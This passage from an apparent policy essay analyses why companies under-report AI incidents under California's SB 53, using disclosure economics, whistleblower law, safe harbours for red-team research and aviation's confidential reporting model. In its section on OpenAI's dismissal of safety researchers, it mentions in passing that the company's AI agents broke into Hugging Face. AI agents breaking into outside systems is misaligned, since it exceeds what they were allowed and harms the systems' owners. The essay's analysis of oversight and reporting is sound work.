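| The organisation does not know | 15 of 32 British public bodies with working AI kept no register of it | An internal inventory and monitoring |
| It judges the matter out of scope | Some US hospitals wrongly decided that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria | Clear definitions, and outside review of borderline decisions |
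| It knows and stays silent | Some employers paid for a bias audit that New York City requires and then chose not to post it | Incentives to report |

The right remedy depends on why a report is missing. The threat of a fine can't make an agency list a system it has never noticed, and better monitoring achieves little if the legal department then classifies every system found as exempt. According to hospital administrators, about seven in ten of the missing reports in the 2008 Medicare study resulted from staff beliefs about what counts as reportable, so stronger incentives alone would probably not have produced them. Nobody seems to have made a similar breakdown for AI companies.

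The causes can also be hard to separate, because an organisation may have a reason to stay ignorant or to read the rules narrowly. Dutch public bodies, for example, avoid extra duties by rating a system as low-risk. California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models less will have fewer incidents to report. A higher fine for hiding known incidents could give companies more reason not to look for them.

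*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to publish how it identifies critical safety incidents and then follow what it has published. But the developer decides how thoroughly to look for them.

### When does reporting pay?

For an organisation that knows it has something to report, a simple model describes the choice. It will report when

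p × L > C

Here p is the chance that someone discovers the organisation's silence, L is what the organisation loses if they do, and C is the extra loss from disclosing, such as bad publicity or a delayed product.

Suppose an AI company finds an incident shortly before releasing a model. If it reports the incident, it will have to postpone the release, at a cost of $5 million. The maximum fine for staying silent is $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 would have set fines for catastrophic incidents at $10 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, so it is worth comparing the two:

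| Chance of discovery | Expected loss with a $1 million fine | Expected loss with a $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million |

Suppose that reporting would cost a company $5 million because it would have to postpone a model. With a $1 million fine, the company would save money by staying silent even if discovery were certain. With a $10 million fine, it would report if the chance of discovery were 90%, but not if it were 10%. The $5 million is a made-up figure, but not an unreasonably high one. SB 53's fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is about $1.4 million a day, though postponing one model would not stop all of a developer's sales.

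Silence would be less attractive if discovery also forced the company to delay. At a 90% chance of discovery, the expected loss from staying silent would then be $5.4 million (0.9 × $6 million), slightly more than the cost of reporting. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

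L also includes more than the fine. Cruise's penalties after its misleading crash reports came to about $2.1 million, but losing its driverless permits probably cost it much more.

However, a large maximum fine may have little effect if regulators seldom impose it. Dutch employers failed to report about half of serious workplace accidents both before and after the maximum fine for not reporting rose more than tenfold. The inspectorate imposed few fines.

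The model treats a company as one careful decision-maker, which it isn't. The engineer who would have to admit a mistake may bear much of C, while shareholders bear most of L. A company could therefore stay silent even when reporting would be in its interest.

### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

A well-known argument in economics is that companies have an incentive to disclose information even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can reveal or withhold facts about a product but cannot lie. If revealing facts costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding one, the buyer will assume that the withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

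Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose average grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer will then expect the silent students to average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. That lowers the expected average of the remaining students to 2.45, so more of them reveal their grades. This continues until only students with the lowest grade have nothing to gain.

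Many AI companies publish no safety test results, even though by this reasoning customers should assume the worst about those companies, and every company with tolerable results should publish them.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce their company's future earnings. In the model Smith presents, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose, so silent managers with bad news can be mistaken for managers who know nothing.

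The effect can be large. Suppose that half of the students have not received any grades yet and cannot prove it. Smith's equations then imply that students with grades below about 2.83 will stay silent, because that is the average an employer will expect of a silent student. Even if only 10% of students have no grades, those with grades below about 2.48 will stay silent, which is roughly a quarter of the students who have grades.

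Incident reports and safety tests fit this model well, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. If companies had to declare when they had no incidents or had run no tests, those with bad news would have to disclose it or lie.

The model does not explain why companies withhold facts that everyone knows they have, such as how much computing power they used in training. Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation in these cases. If revealing a grade were as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, students with grades below 2.4 would stay silent even though everyone knew they had grades. The argument also depends on buyers caring about the information. A company loses little by hiding its training data if customers choose an AI model only for its price and ability.

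These models assume that managers care only about their company's short-term share price. In practice, as Smith notes, managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. AI companies have also volunteered embarrassing incidents, so not every disclosure is forced by outsiders.

### Employees who know

Employees can raise the chance of discovery more than almost anyone else, because they often know about an incident before outsiders have any reason to look. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If fear of losing their jobs halves each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one tells the regulator falls to about 40%.

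In practice, employees' decisions about whether to report depend on one another. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. Each employee may have assumed that someone else had reported it.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

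Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any who are accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

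LawAI explains that California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, including a company's failure to report an incident. The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is narrower. It covers only certain employees, and the danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion in property damage.

Neither law protects contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. The state's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum fine for failing to report an incident. A lawsuit by the employee could cost a company far more, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

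The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people than California law does, including contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. LawAI thinks the lack of protection for relatives matters in California because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. Officials could match these reports with the incidents that companies have reported. Capture–recapture would overestimate the total number of incidents, however, because employees have the most reason to report an incident when their company has not. A count of the incidents that only employees reported would still be useful, because each one that proved genuine and reportable would be an omission from a company's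 disclosures.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three of its safety researchers. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or say what each researcher had done with it.

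The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

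The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a reasonable confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator important information. Judging the case would require seeing the messages and the policy.

The dismissals could make discovery less likely, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and evaluators rely on employees to learn which records to request. SB 53 might not protect these employees, because its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists or evaluators such as METR. A written agreement on what staff may share with an evaluator would protect them better and make real breaches easier to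 prove.

### Records requests and outside researchers

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal AI systems that a public agency has not listed, as they did in Canada. They are much less useful for finding what AI companies have failed to report, because California keeps both companies' incident reports and employees' reports secret. But the secrecy also makes reporting less risky for a company's reputation, since it can tell the state about an incident without making headlines.

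Outside researchers can find flaws in a model by testing it, but they may lose their accounts or be sued for doing so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers may respond by choosing safer topics or sharing their findings only with close contacts. Much of this evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions, so it establishes that the problem exists without measuring how common it is.

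The paper proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies. Companies could also review suspensions through a transparent appeals process.

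A researcher who is safe from punishment still needs somewhere to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that some of the channels existed. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately.

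FLARE-AI is meant to fix this with a single form that has six required fields and can send the same report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. If a report goes only to the developer, it helps a company that did not know about the flaw, but the company can still keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet is riskier for the company when other organisations also have the report.

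### How aviation lowers the cost of reporting

Aviation's confidential reporting system takes the opposite approach by giving people little to lose by reporting. It dates from 1976 and receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. Anyone can report an actual or potential safety problem, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The reports go to NASA as a third party, not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). The system's professional staff are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots.

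In return, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations. NASA lists the main conditions: the violation must have been inadvertent, the person must report it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found that person in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Neither the waiver nor the promise of confidentiality covers accidents or crimes. According to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule even when it waives the penalty.

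No-blame reporting works partly because a regulator can still discover and punish violations that go unreported. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake, and there is a 20% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days. Filing a report takes little time and, because it waives the suspension, saves the pilot an expected 12 days. If the FAA had no chance of finding out, the pilot would gain nothing from the waiver.

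The number of reports does not measure how often these problems happen. People choose whether to report, and the waiver gives them an extra reason to report violations the FAA might discover anyway. Several people may report the same event, and other events may go unreported. The reports are still valuable for learning how mistakes happen, which a rate would not show.

Shrishak has proposed a similar system for AI near misses. According to a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, reporting should be voluntary, confidential and easy, and should bring limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would run the database and give reporters proof of submission that they could later show to a regulator.

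Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and each other. Yet companies have shared little with the AI Incident Database. One reason is that a company that shares an incident bears most of the downside, such as bad publicity, while its competitors get much of the benefit.

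Aviation's anonymity and immunity for people who report incidents would be hard to reproduce in AI. Removing a pilot's name usually hides who the pilot was, but only a few companies make frontier AI, and the technical details of an incident could easily identify one of them. Immunity is worth little to a company that faces only a small fine. If the company has a 10% chance of being fined $1 million, immunity is worth $100,000, which will not persuade it to accept a delay that costs $5 million.

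### Punishing concealment more than the event

Heavier penalties for an incident can discourage companies from reporting it. Let E be the penalty for the incident itself and F the extra penalty for hiding it. A company that reports pays E for certain. A company that stays silent pays E + F, but only if someone finds out. Leaving aside the other costs of disclosure, it will report when

p × (E + F) > E

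or, rearranged, when

F > E × (1 − p) / p

| Chance of discovery | F must exceed, if E is $2 million | F must exceed, if E is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 million | $90 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $0.2 million | $1.1 million |

A legislator who raises the penalty for incidents from $2 million to $10 million also has to multiply the penalty for hiding them by five, or make discovery more likely. Otherwise, some companies that would have reported will stay silent. Removing the penalty for incidents would solve this problem but weaken the incentive to prevent them. Aviation regulators compromise by waiving penalties for honest mistakes and keeping them for deliberate violations.

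SB 53 follows this principle only in part. It fines a company for failing to report an incident, not for having one. But a report may reveal that the company broke its own safety framework, which carries the same maximum fine of $1 million. E and F are then equal, so the company is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 50%, even before counting the cost of a delay. A smaller framework fine for companies that report promptly, or a larger fine for concealment, would lower that threshold.

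To punish concealment, a regulator also has to prove that the company knew about the incident, so a company could respond to a larger penalty by keeping fewer records. SB 53 requires developers to keep whatever they redact from the documents they publish under it for five years, but it has no such rule for the internal logs that would show when a developer learned of an incident.
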